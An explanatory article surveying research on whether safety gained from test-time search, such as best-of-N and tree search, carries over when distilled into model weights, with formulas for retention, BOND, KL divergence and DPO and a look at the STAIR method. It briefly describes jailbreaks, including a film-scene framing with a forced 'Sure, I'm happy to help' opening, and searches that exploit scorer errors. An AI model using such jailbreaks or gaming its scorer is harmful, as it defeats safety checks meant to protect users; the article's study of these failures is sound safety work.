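# Do safety gains from test-time search survive being distilled back into model weights?

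## Test-time search, distillation and what it means for a gain to survive

A large language model writes an answer one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution determined by the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. The same request can therefore get a harmful answer in one run and a harmless answer in another. Researchers call a model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

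Developers can make a model safer by training it further, which changes its weights. They can also leave the weights alone and use extra computation while the model is answering, which is called *test-time search*. For example, the model might write eight drafts, from which a second program picks the safest, or it might reason for several pages before it replies. The safety then comes partly from the procedure around the model, which the developer has to run again on every request.

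*Distillation* is meant to remove the need to search on every prompt. The developer trains the model on the results of its own searches so that it learns to produce such answers without searching. Doing a computation once in training instead of repeating it for each prompt is called *amortization*, and it can save a lot of compute. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that one kind of search with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 9.3 petaFLOPs (quadrillions of arithmetic operations) per query, while training the same model once on the preferences of the same scoring program takes about 72,840. The paper presents this comparison as an argument for search, but by its figures, training uses less compute in total after about 7,800 queries, which a widely used assistant receives within minutes.

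The economics are plain enough. Whether the safety moves into the weights along with the answers is much less so.

### Ways of searching

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses the harmful request "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" This request can serve as the example for every kind of search. Suppose a model complies with it in some drafts and declines in others.

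The simplest search is *best-of-N*. The model writes N complete drafts independently, a *scorer* gives each one a number, and the user sees only the highest-scoring draft. The scorer can be anything that ranks candidates. It is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, but it can also be a safety classifier, a human reader, or the model itself. If seven of eight drafts name a hacking app and the eighth explains that breaking into a network is an invasion of privacy, a good scorer ranks the eighth highest and the user never sees the other seven. Best-of-N is "perhaps the most widely used" method of its kind, according to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025).

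*Beam search* keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers, extends each by a step, scores the extensions and discards all but the best. A draft that opens by agreeing to help with the wifi would drop out after a few words. The scorer therefore has to handle partial text. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out the usual terms, which are *outcome reward model* for a scorer that gives one number to a whole answer and *process reward model* for one that scores each step.

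*Tree search*, usually Monte Carlo tree search, looks further ahead. It generates several continuations of a partial response, scores how they end, and uses those scores to rate the partial response. It then mostly explores branches that have scored well so far, but occasionally returns to ones it has tried less.

A model can also improve a single answer through *critique and revision*, in which it writes a draft, criticises it, and then revises it to address the criticism. In an example from Bai and colleagues, the model first recommended a fictitious app for hacking into a neighbour's network. When asked to identify what was harmful in its reply, it wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When asked to rewrite the reply, it advised against the hacking and warned of legal trouble.

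Finally, in *long reasoning*, the model writes intermediate text before its answer, where it may consider complying and then reject the idea. No outside scorer selects the answer. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) therefore calls long reasoning internal scaling, and calls sampling or searching under a scorer external scaling.

More elaborate searches are not always better for safety. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three searches against an attack that gets around a model's safety training, using Meta's Llama 3 8B as the policy and a small safety classifier as the scorer. At a budget of about 90 trillion operations, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. Widening the beam cut the attack's success rate from 78% to 56% but took 2.6 times the computation. The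 scorer has to run each time a search checks an unfinished answer. Qiu and colleagues add that safety questions tend to be open-ended, so a search cannot take a majority vote among drafts as it might in maths.

Revision has a better record against best-of-N, at least on general prompts. Li and colleagues tested a method that draws five drafts, has the model explain why the highest-scoring draft is better than the lowest-scoring one, and uses the explanation to write five more. After two such revisions, 15 drafts in all, its answers won 65% of comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5% of comparisons with best-of-60. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and the prompts came from tests of instruction following and general preference.

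### One round of expert iteration

The teacher and student in this kind of distillation are the same model under different conditions. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026), the teacher is a copy of the model that is given extra information, while the student sees only the prompt. Training reduces the divergence between the two, usually measured as *KL divergence*, which expresses how far one probability distribution is from another. The student can train on text the teacher wrote, or it can write the text itself and be corrected using the teacher's probabilities. The second method is a form of *on-policy training*, which means training on what the current model has just produced. Training only on the teacher's text gives the student no practice in continuing its own, and in the paper's comparison this method was faster at first but levelled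 off at a lower performance.

In a full round, the developer collects several thousand harmful and harmless requests, including the wifi request. The current model writes eight drafts for each. The scorer ranks the drafts, and the developer stores each request with its winner, which for the wifi request is the draft that declines and gives a reason. In plain fine-tuning, the developer then adjusts the weights to make the winning drafts more probable. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), the developer instead trains on pairs of a better and a worse draft, adjusting the weights to favour the better one without a separate reward model. After training, a user who sends the wifi request gets a single answer from the new weights, with no extra drafts or scorer. If the training has worked, that answer is much more likely to be a refusal than before.

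The developer can stop there or repeat the process, which is called *expert iteration*. The new, safer model generates another eight drafts, the search selects the one the scorer rates safest, which may or may not be safer in fact, and the developer trains the model again on that draft. Each pass through this loop is a *round*.

The name comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), in which Anthony, Tian and Barber trained a neural network to play the board game Hex. They called the slow tree search the expert and the fast network the apprentice. In their analysis, how fast the network improves depends on how far the search outplays it, which caps what it can gain in a round, and on how much of that gap the network closes.

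They also found that it matters what the apprentice copies. One network trained on the move the search chose, and another on how often the search tried each possible move. Both failed to predict the search's choice about 47% of the time, yet the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. (On the Elo rating scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.) How often the search tried the other moves carried information that the chosen move alone did not, and a developer who stores only the best of eight drafts discards that kind of information.

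DeepMind independently developed the same loop for Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) described tree search as a "policy improvement operator", a procedure that takes a policy and produces a stronger one. The program, AlphaGo Zero, trained its network to match the search's move probabilities and then used the network to guide the next search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook a world-champion chess program after four hours of training.

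The final score of a board game is never wrong because the rules determine who won, but no such rules determine whether an answer about wifi passwords was safe.

Bai and colleagues combined search and distillation in their method, Constitutional AI. They took 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies, about three quarters of them machine-written. A model trained only to be helpful answered these prompts, then critiqued and revised its answers four times, each time under one of sixteen written principles picked at random. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and the later ones brought smaller improvements. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, leaving them out and asking for a revision directly made no noticeable difference. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

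The resulting model was less harmful than the purely helpful one but more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm. It became much less harmful than both after a further stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model chose the less harmful of two answers and those choices shaped the reward. When this stage ran too long, the trained model became harsh with users or added stock phrases of comfort to most of its replies.

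Constitutional AI went through its revision stage once, but other work on language models has repeated the cycle of search and training. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (Xie, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) ran tree search over the steps of a model's reasoning, paired the best and worst steps at each depth, trained on the pairs with DPO and searched again with the new model. Accuracy on a set of grade-school maths problems rose by 5.9 points to 81.8%. The paper's theoretical argument for sampling new drafts in every round also applies to safety. If the current model often gives a particular bad answer that a fixed set of examples almost never contains, training on that set does little to discourage the answer, and it can persist for many rounds.

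### Retention and residual search gain

How much of the revisions' safety did the model of Bai and colleagues keep? Nobody can work it out from their paper. They scored the revisions with a preference model and the finished models by crowdworkers' comparisons, and the two scales do not convert into each other. The model that learned from the revisions was also not the one that wrote them, so it is unclear which model should count as the starting point. A usable measure needs three figures on a single scale:

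retention = (safety of the distilled model − safety of the base model) / (safety of the searching base model − safety of the base model)

The base model and the distilled model each answer once, without searching. Retention is 0 if the distilled model is only as safe as the base model when neither searches, and 1 (100%) if it is as safe without search as the base model was with search. The ratio has the same form as the "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 for strong models that learn from weaker supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) treats that measure as standard.

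*Residual search gain* is the additional safety that comes from running search with the distilled model, and so what a developer loses by switching search off. Retention, by contrast, measures how much of the original search's benefit has reached the weights.

A distilled network can keep nearly all of the gain from search and still play much better when search is added. In Hex, the best apprentice that Anthony and colleagues trained on plain tree search won 87 of 162 games against its teacher, so it had kept essentially all of the gain. A tree search guided by this apprentice beat plain tree search in 97% of games, whereas plain search with twice the effort won only 56%. The gap between playing with and without search also stayed large in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network, after 40 days and 29 million games of training, was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

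The opposite can also happen. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), students trained only on a teacher's final answers could not make use of extra computation, even when explicitly told to reason for longer. The tasks tested reasoning, not safety, but the result means that a small residual search gain is ambiguous. Search may have nothing left to add, or the model may have lost the ability to search effectively.

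Li and colleagues report figures that allow a rough estimate of retention. On XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones, their base model scored 87.8. The same model scored 89.8 after DPO training, and the base model with search scored 90.4. Retention would therefore be (89.8 − 87.8) / (90.4 − 87.8), or 77%. This is an analogue at best, because the DPO model learned from the best and worst of five plain drafts and was not trained on the search's revisions. The estimate is also fragile, because the search adds only two or three points and a handful of changed answers can shift the ratio by tens of percentage points. With a different scorer, the search reached 89.8, and retention would be 100%. With more drafts and revisions, it reached 89.6, and retention would be 111%.

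A large search gain makes the retention ratio steadier, but the ratio can then be high even when the distilled model fails far more often than the search. Suppose a hypothetical model gives an unsafe answer in 20% of its drafts, the drafts are independent, every request carries the same risk and the scorer never errs. Best-of-8 fails only when all eight drafts are unsafe, which happens with probability 0.2^8, or about 2.6 in a million. If the search is distilled into a model that fails 2% of the time when it answers once, safety rises from 80% to 98%, compared with 99.9997% for the search, and retention is 90%.

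| Invented example | Unsafe answers per million requests |
|---|---|
| Base model, one draft | 200,000 |
| Base model, best-of-8 | 2.6 |
| Distilled model, one draft | 20,000 |
| Distilled model, best-of-8 | effectively none |

For a developer who cares about the average answer, a retention of 90% is a success. But the distilled model fails nearly 8,000 times as often as the search it replaced. If the search was meant to make catastrophic answers rare, most of its benefit is gone, and this loss barely shows in the average. To come within a factor of ten of the search's failure rate, the distilled model would need a retention of about 99.99%. Ordinary benchmarks cannot confirm such a figure. Even a model with 99% retention would fail only once in 500 requests, and a test of 300 requests would more often than not show no failures.

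The example overstates the benefit of search because it treats drafts as independent, when in practice some requests are harder than others. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a model succeeded on a small set of coding tasks 53.3% of the time with one draft and 98.2% of the time with eight. If every draft had the same, independent chance of success, eight drafts would have succeeded 99.8% of the time, so the search failed about eight times as often as the simple formula implies. In the extreme case, a model's 20% failure rate comes entirely from one request in five on which every draft is unsafe, and best-of-8 would not help at all. The factor of 8,000 is therefore not a forecast, since the true ratio in any application depends on how the failures cluster.

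### The argument in five premises

A high retention figure is not enough to show that safety gains survive distillation, because a model that perfectly copies a bad search also has a retention of 100%. The argument that the gains survive has five premises, and all of them must hold.

1. Search finds safer answers. It can do so only where the model already produces them now and then. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes this the central premise of the whole approach: the original policy must give good answers a non-negligible probability. If a model complies with the wifi request in every draft, the scorer has nothing to choose from.

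2. The scorer ranks the answers correctly. A rare error can matter a great deal, because search seeks out whatever scores highest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, work through a case in which 1% of drafts are unsafe, pass the safety filter and outscore every safe draft. Best-of-100 then returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time, and best-of-500 at least 99%. Such errors stay invisible if the same scorer also does the marking. On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, Li and colleagues report that search lifted an already aligned Llama model from −6.4 to −3.6, but the points came from the reward model that had guided the search.

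3. The model can learn to produce the safer answers without searching. The Hex apprentice managed the equivalent. An earlier network for Atari games, which Anthony and colleagues cite as their point of comparison, fell well short of its tree-search teacher even with 800,000 moves to learn from. Some of what a search achieves may depend on having several attempts, and a single answer is a single attempt.

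4. The learned behaviour holds on new prompts. A search runs afresh on every request, so the question hardly arises for it. As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) has it, search plans well from one position but learns nothing that carries over to others, while a neural network can generalise. Distillation therefore stakes everything on generalisation. The refusal to break into a neighbour's wifi should extend to the same request wrapped in a short story, and it should not extend to a user who has forgotten the password of their own router.

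5. Repetition does not undo the gain. Each round trains on what the previous round's model wrote, which leaves room for slow drift, for a loss of variety and for a scorer's mistake to harden into habit. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, found that self-distilled models matched or beat models trained by reinforcement learning on average performance while giving substantially less varied answers. Best-of-8 is worth little if the eight drafts are nearly the same draft.

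## How best-of-N search is copied into a policy

A short formula gives the probability that best-of-N search will return any particular answer, given the scorer and the model that generates the candidates. A model trained to copy the search therefore has an exact target, and a developer can measure how far it falls short.

### How the search changes the odds

Take a single prompt and suppose for now that no two drafts get the same score. Every possible answer then has a quantile, u, which is the share of the model's own drafts that score no higher. The median answer has u = 0.5 and the best has u = 1. For best-of-N to return a given answer, one of the N drafts must be that answer and the other N − 1 must all score lower. The answer can turn up in any of N positions, and the chance that all the others score lower is u^(N−1). Hence:

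probability under best-of-N = probability under the base model × N × u^(N−1)

With eight drafts, the multiplier is 8u^7. An answer at the top of the ranking becomes eight times as likely, the largest possible increase. The median answer becomes 16 times less likely, and an answer at the tenth percentile more than a million times less likely. The break-even point is u = 0.74, so roughly the top quarter of answers become more likely and the rest become less likely. The formula depends only on rank, so a scorer that gives a refusal 0.9 and a hacking guide 0.1 has the same effect on the search as one that gives them 0.51 and 0.49.

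Real answers are discrete, so a model can write the same one twice. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, derives the exact formula, which replaces the factor N with a correction between 1 and N. The correction is smallest for the worst answer. Best-of-N returns that answer only if all N drafts are identical to it, so its probability falls from p to p^N.

### How far the search moves the model

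The KL divergence between best-of-N and the base model is the average logarithm of the multiplier, taken over the answers the search returns. That logarithm is log N + (N − 1) log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/N, which gives:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

For eight drafts, the KL divergence from the starting model is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For a thousand drafts it is only 5.9. Developers track this divergence because a model that stays close to its starting point probably keeps most of its abilities.

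*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula, which researchers had quoted as exact for years, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence for this model cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. With eight drafts, the true divergence is 0.67 nats and the formula gives 1.20. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a second proof of the same correction.

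The formula is accurate when every possible answer has a low probability. With eight drafts, the error is at most 112 times the probability of the most likely answer, so it is negligible for long, varied text. The error can be large for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at about 20 drafts. It could also be large for a model that refuses most harmful requests with the same stock sentence.

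They also show that the win rate, meaning how often the search's answer outscores a single draft from the base model, with ties counting as half, is at most N/(N + 1). With N = 8, for example, the search picks from eight drafts and the base model writes a ninth. Without ties, each of the nine is equally likely to be the best, so the search wins eight times in nine, or 89%. Ties lower the win rate, which never exceeds 75% in the two-answer example.

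The divergence and the win rate don't depend on what the scorer rewards. If the scorer assigned each answer a fixed random number, best-of-8 would still have a divergence of about 1.20 nats and a win rate of about 89% under that scorer. A high win rate under the scorer used in the search is therefore not evidence of safety.

If the scorer is sound, though, best-of-N is a good policy to copy. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) cites a theoretical result that no other policy has a higher win rate against the base model for the same divergence from it. However, in a small model with three possible answers, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N fell very slightly short of that optimum.

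### The search as a reinforcement learning problem

Developers had fine-tuned models on best-of-N winners before 2024, as Meta did for Llama 2. Sessa and colleagues introduced Best-of-N Distillation (BOND), which trains the model to match the whole best-of-N distribution. The only unknown in the formula for that distribution is an answer's quantile, the share of the model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. BOND estimates this share by sampling several more answers to the prompt.

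The target turns out to be the solution of a familiar problem. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer looks for the policy that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base model)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Best-of-N multiplies by u^(N−1), which is the same as exp((N − 1) log u). The search is therefore the optimal policy for a reward of log u and a β of 1/(N − 1). More drafts mean a lower price for leaving the base model, and for best-of-8 the price is 1/7.

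The two policies match exactly when scores vary continuously. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) also analyzes a discrete case with d equally likely answers, where the same reward leaves a small gap between the policies. For eight drafts, the gap is roughly 1/(6d²) nats.

A logarithmic reward rises by 3.9 when an answer moves from the first percentile to the median, but by only 0.7 when it moves from the median to the top. Best-of-N therefore mostly rewards avoiding bad answers, which helps safety if the bad answers are the unsafe ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this emphasis and the reliance on ranks make the reward harder to exploit than raw scores.

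### Why one direction spreads and the other narrows

To copy the search, the developer trains the model to reduce the KL divergence between its distribution of answers and that of best-of-N. KL divergence is asymmetric, so its value depends on the direction in which it is measured. *Forward KL* averages over the answers best-of-N selects and is large when the model gives some of them little probability. *Backward KL* averages over the model's own answers and is large when the model produces answers that best-of-N would rarely return.

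The forward and backward KL lead to different kinds of training. Reducing the forward KL means raising the probability of the answers the search picked, which is ordinary fine-tuning. Reducing the backward KL is a policy gradient, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, and the scorer ranks it against drafts from the base model. The update then makes the answer more or less likely according to its log quantile, with a penalty for distance from the base model.

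If the model could match the search perfectly, both divergences would reach zero at the same point and the choice would not matter. It matters when the match is imperfect. Return to the invented model that gives unsafe answers 20% of the time. Suppose that on the wifi request its safe answers divide equally between refusing with a reason and suggesting a lawful way to get online, and that the scorer rates these two equally. Best-of-8 keeps the equal division and almost eliminates the unsafe answers. Compare two flawed students:

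| Invented example | Refuses | Suggests lawful way | Helps hack | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 (the target) | 50% | 50% | 0.0003% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread student | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 2% | 0.0003% | 1.27 | 0.60 |

The spread student is a much better copy by forward KL, although it helps with the hack one time in ten. Forward KL averages over the search's winning answers, so it penalizes the unsafe answers only for taking a tenth of the probability away from the safe ones. The narrow student is better by backward KL. It is as safe as the search, but it almost never gives one of the two good answers. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes a general form of this trade-off between fine-tuning on accepted answers, which can leave probability on answers that fail, and reinforcement learning, which avoids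 failures but may drop some solutions.

The narrowing gets worse as the search gets stronger. If the target were best-of-2, with 4% unsafe answers, backward KL would be 0.03 for the spread student and 0.64 for the narrow one, so it would favour the spread student instead. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this happens in general with pass/fail rewards. As β shrinks, any advantage in pass rate eventually outweighs closeness to the base model. A policy that cannot match the target then drifts towards a few reliable answers.

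Forward KL requires samples from the target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) calls such sampling intractable for the usual reinforcement learning target. Sampling from the best-of-N target is easy because the developer just runs the search, though each training example requires N drafts.

The developer's rule for storing winners also affects what the policy learns. With a pass/fail scorer, one common recipe keeps every draft that passes. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* notes that this weights each prompt in proportion to its pass rate and drops prompts the model never solves. The model therefore gets the least safety training on the requests where it fails most. Keeping one winner per prompt gives every prompt equal weight, but when all eight drafts are unsafe, the stored winner is unsafe too.

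BOND combines forward and backward KL in a weighted average called the *Jeffreys divergence*. Sessa and colleagues tested it on summarizing news articles, using a scorer that measured whether the article supported the summary. They took best-of-8 as the target and trained with forward KL alone, backward KL alone, and an equal mixture. The mixture reduced both divergences. Its summaries ranked about as high under the scorer as those from backward KL alone, and higher than those from forward KL alone. The pattern was the same for best-of-4 and best-of-16. This is good evidence about matching a scorer's ranking, but the task involved nothing dangerous.

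### Why rounds multiply

Best-of-2 search samples two drafts and returns the better one. If a new model learns to write these better drafts directly, each of its drafts is already the best of two from the original model. Running best-of-2 on the new model therefore returns the best of four original drafts, and another round would return the best of eight. In general, M rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one best-of-n^M search with the original model, as long as every round copies the search perfectly.

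| Perfect rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent single search | KL bound (nats) | Win rate bound | Unsafe answers, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-2 | 0.19 | 67% | 4% |
| 2 | Best-of-4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.16% |
| 3 | Best-of-8 | 1.20 | 89% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | Best-of-1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | effectively none |

Ten rounds with two drafts each match a single search over more than a thousand drafts, but only if training copies each round's search perfectly. Each perfect round squares the failure rate in the last column. If training instead adds one percentage point of unsafe answers per round, the failure rate goes from 20% to 5%, 1.25% and 1.02%. Neither more rounds nor a stronger search can get it below 1%, because each round of training adds that point again.

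Copying best-of-N directly is difficult when N is large. Each training example would need N drafts, and the formula raises the estimated quantile to the power N − 1, which magnifies any error in the estimate. BOND therefore keeps n small and repeatedly copies the best of n drafts from an *anchor*, a saved version of the model that starts as the base model and is updated during training. In the summarization experiment, Sessa and colleagues replaced the anchor with the current model every 1,000 steps. Scores kept rising, whereas with a fixed anchor they levelled off, soonest for the smallest N. At a given distance from the base model, the two methods scored about equally well.

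The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three answers per prompt, two from the anchor and one from the model being trained. The model learns to imitate the better anchor answer. Its own answer gets a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers and no penalty otherwise. The penalty is log 16 because a median answer scores below both with probability 1/4, which makes its average penalty (log 16)/4 = log 2, the same as under the ideal reward.

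The anchor in J-BOND also moves a little at every step, as a running average of the model's recent weights. On Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this raised the score as much as replacing the anchor every 50 steps, but with clearly less divergence from the original. J-BOND also reached higher scores for a given divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning at four values of β. Google used it for several released models, including Gemma 1.1, whose 7B version beat a comparable Mistral model on safety. That result compares two companies' models and doesn't measure retention, which would require running best-of-N on the original Gemma.

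Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) showed in *Faster WIND* that if the loop runs forever, with each round starting from the last one's best-of-n, the policy converges on giving only the top-scoring answers to each prompt. Even answers that score slightly lower disappear. If every round also blends in some of the original model, the loop instead settles at the equilibrium of a game in which two players each try to give the better-scoring answer and are penalized for moving away from the original model. A moving anchor alone does not keep the policy near the original model, because the anchor changes as the policy is trained.

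Yang and colleagues' own method, WIND, directly targets a close approximation of that equilibrium and needs only two answers per prompt. They trained Llama 3 8B with it for three rounds and compared the results with a variant of J-BOND. On a chat test that GPT-4 marked out of ten, the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 after the first round to 7.78 after the third, while WIND rose from 7.99 to 8.20. The differences are modest, and the tests covered chat, maths and general knowledge. Still, the J-BOND result shows that in practice a second or third round need not improve on the first, even though the n^M identity implies that perfect rounds would.

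### Learning from pairs

Fine-tuning on winners ignores the seven drafts that lost. DPO makes use of a loser as well. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in 2023 from the optimal policy described above. If that policy multiplies base probabilities by exp(reward/β), then anyone who knows the probabilities can work backwards to the reward. It equals β × log(policy probability / base probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt and so cancels when two answers are compared. The usual model of preferences takes the chance that a person prefers answer w to answer l to be σ(reward of w − reward of l), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Fitting the policy to recorded preferences then means minimizing:

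loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/π_base(w)] − β log[π(l)/π_base(l)] )

Here π is the policy in training, w the winner and l the loser. The developer can train on a stored file of pairs.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between its two terms, so training can reduce it by making the losing answer less likely, even if the winning answer also becomes less likely. The lost probability may go to answers that nobody scored. For safety, DPO has the advantage of training directly against a known bad answer, which plain imitation never does, but it gives weaker control over what replaces that answer.

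DPO also has no natural stopping point when it copies best-of-N. In an exact copy of best-of-8, the difference between the two logarithms would average about 18 when w and l are the best and worst of eight drafts. By the quantile formula, this difference is 7 × (log u_w − log u_l), and the part in parentheses averages about 2.6. If the scorer always picks the same winner, the DPO loss keeps falling as the difference grows past that point. Some methods instead aim for a particular difference. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) lists two that train on the best and worst drafts with a loss similar to that of IPO, a relative of DPO with a fixed target.

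### A comparison inside one system

Imitation and DPO can both train on stored text, while on-policy training takes more compute because it needs new text throughout. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) compares several of these options in one system. The paper is about retrieval and question answering, not safety, and its "search" means looking things up in Wikipedia.

The system alternates reinforcement learning with self-distillation. The model attempts each question five times, and the developer picks the correct attempt that used the fewest lookups. A frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and sees the list of lookups from that attempt. The student sees only the question and writes its own attempt, and training moves its next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter model after three cycles. Entropy measures how varied the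 model's word choices are, and the last column gives the share that remained after a stage of distillation.

| How the student learned | Correct answers | Entropy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, on its own text | 44.0% | 69% |
| Jensen-Shannon (a symmetric divergence), on its own text | 43.6% | 74% |
| Backward KL, on its own text | 42.8% | 41% |
| Imitation of the picked attempts | 42.8% | 52% |
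| No distillation | 42.6% | not reported |

Backward KL narrowed the model most, as the theory predicts. More surprisingly, imitation (fine-tuning on selected answers) removed about half the entropy, although it is supposed to spread probability across answers. This is probably because the student saw only one chosen attempt per question, much like the Hex network that learned only from the chosen move. By contrast, the teacher in the top row supplied a probability for every possible next word.

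The loss of variety hurt the next round of training. During the second distillation stage, accuracy on held-out questions rose from 42.9% to 43.8%, while entropy fell to 69% of its starting value. Liang and colleagues then restarted reinforcement learning from several points in that stage. The next stage reached 43.7% when it started from the point where 86% of the entropy remained, but only 43.2% when it started from the end, where the model was most accurate. Five attempts at a question originally included an average of 4.3 different ones, but only 3.0 by the end. The accuracy gaps in the table are small, under a point and a half, but the entropy gaps are large and are most relevant to a developer who plans to search again.

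The teacher's input mattered even more than the divergence. When it contained the whole successful attempt, including the answer, the final model scored 42.0%, worse than with no distillation. A teacher that already has the answer gives little probability to looking anything up. The student learned to do the same without having the answer, and its lookups fell from 2.1 to 1.4 per question.

### Copies that fall short, and training for the search

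Some of the newest direct comparisons between best-of-N and a distilled policy come from robot control, where researchers can measure success without a learned judge. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) reports results that varied by task. On one manipulation task, the distilled policy matched best-of-N's 96% success rate but took longer to reach it. On another, best-of-N reached 91% and no distillation setting worked. On a set of puzzles, the distilled policy peaked at about 30% and then declined, while best-of-N climbed to 40%. The distilled policy learned by following the scorer's gradient rather than by imitating winners, so it can move outside the range of actions that the original policy proposes, which best-of-N cannot do.

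*FASTER* (2026) tested imitating the winning action and found it substantially worse than a method that keeps the selection step. The paper attributes this to the scorer still being trained, which meant the action it scored highest kept changing. A safety scorer usually stays fixed within a round, so this problem may matter less for safety distillation.

*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a robot policy that learned from tree search. Without guidance at run time, the policy's success rate rose from 13.3% to 20.0% after one round of distillation and 46.7% after two. Guidance from a scorer still helped at every stage. The first-round policy succeeded 66.7% of the time when guided by the second-round scorer, well above the second-round policy's success rate without guidance.

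Given residual gains of that size, a developer may prefer to keep the search and train the model to work well with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* describes this approach, *inference-aware fine-tuning*, which optimizes the answer that best-of-N selects instead of the typical draft. Only one of the N drafts then needs to be good, so the others can stay varied. The developer can also replace a faulty scorer without retraining the model, which is impossible once the scorer's choices are in the weights. However, every request requires N drafts, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained this way to be safe when it answers only once.

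## Experiments that train safety search into a model over several rounds

*STAIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole loop of search, training and renewed search with safety as the goal. It runs three rounds on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B, aiming to make them resist *jailbreaks*, prompts that disguise a harmful request so that a safety-trained model complies. Models often learn to refuse by opening with an apology, and a jailbreak that gets a model past its first few words can get the rest of the answer too. For instance, a user might ask for the wifi hack as a scene in a film and tell the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". STAIR trains the model to reason about what a request would lead to before answering.

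### How STAIR searches

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on nearly 20,000 answers that GPT-4o had written as a series of titled steps and a final answer. After this *format training*, a tree search can treat every step in the model's reasoning as a node to branch from.

The search starts from the prompt and works down, at each point choosing the step with the highest value of

average reward + 1.5 × √(ln(visits to the parent step) / visits to this step)

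The second term is large for steps the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches the edge of the tree, the model writes four possible next steps. The search picks one at random, lets the model finish the answer from there, and credits the answer's reward to every step that led to it. The search repeats this 200 times per prompt, or about two million times per round of roughly 10,000 prompts.

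The model scores its own answers. It labels each one safe or unsafe and rates its helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the method rescales both ratings to run from −1 to 1. With S for safety and H for helpfulness, the reward is

R = S·H + 2S = S × (H + 2)

Because H + 2 is always between 1 and 3, only safety determines the sign of the reward. Helpfulness raises the reward for a safe answer and lowers it for an unsafe one. For the wifi request, a bare refusal that the model rates as safe but useless gets 1, and a very helpful lawful suggestion gets 3. A vague hacking guide gets −1, and a working one gets −3.

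Zhang and colleagues derived the formula from three requirements. Any safe answer must outrank any unsafe one. Helpfulness must count in favour of safe answers and against unsafe ones. And if either quality is held at a suitable constant, differences in reward must equal differences in the other quality, so that the search behaves like an ordinary search with one goal. Assuming that the effect of extra helpfulness depends only on safety, they prove that the last two requirements force the form

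R = F(S)·H + S − C·F(S) + constant

where F is positive for safe answers and negative for unsafe ones, and C is the constant level of helpfulness. Setting F(S) = S and C = −1 gives STAIR's reward. Setting C = 0 would give S × (H + 1), under which a useless refusal and a useless attempt at a hacking guide would both earn zero, so the first requirement would fail.

The guarantee covers finished answers but not the steps that lead to them, because a step's value is an average. Suppose one step always leads to a bare refusal and has a value of 1. Another leads to an ideal safe answer 90% of the time and to a working hacking guide 10% of the time. The second step's value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4, so the search ranks it higher even though it sometimes leads to harm.

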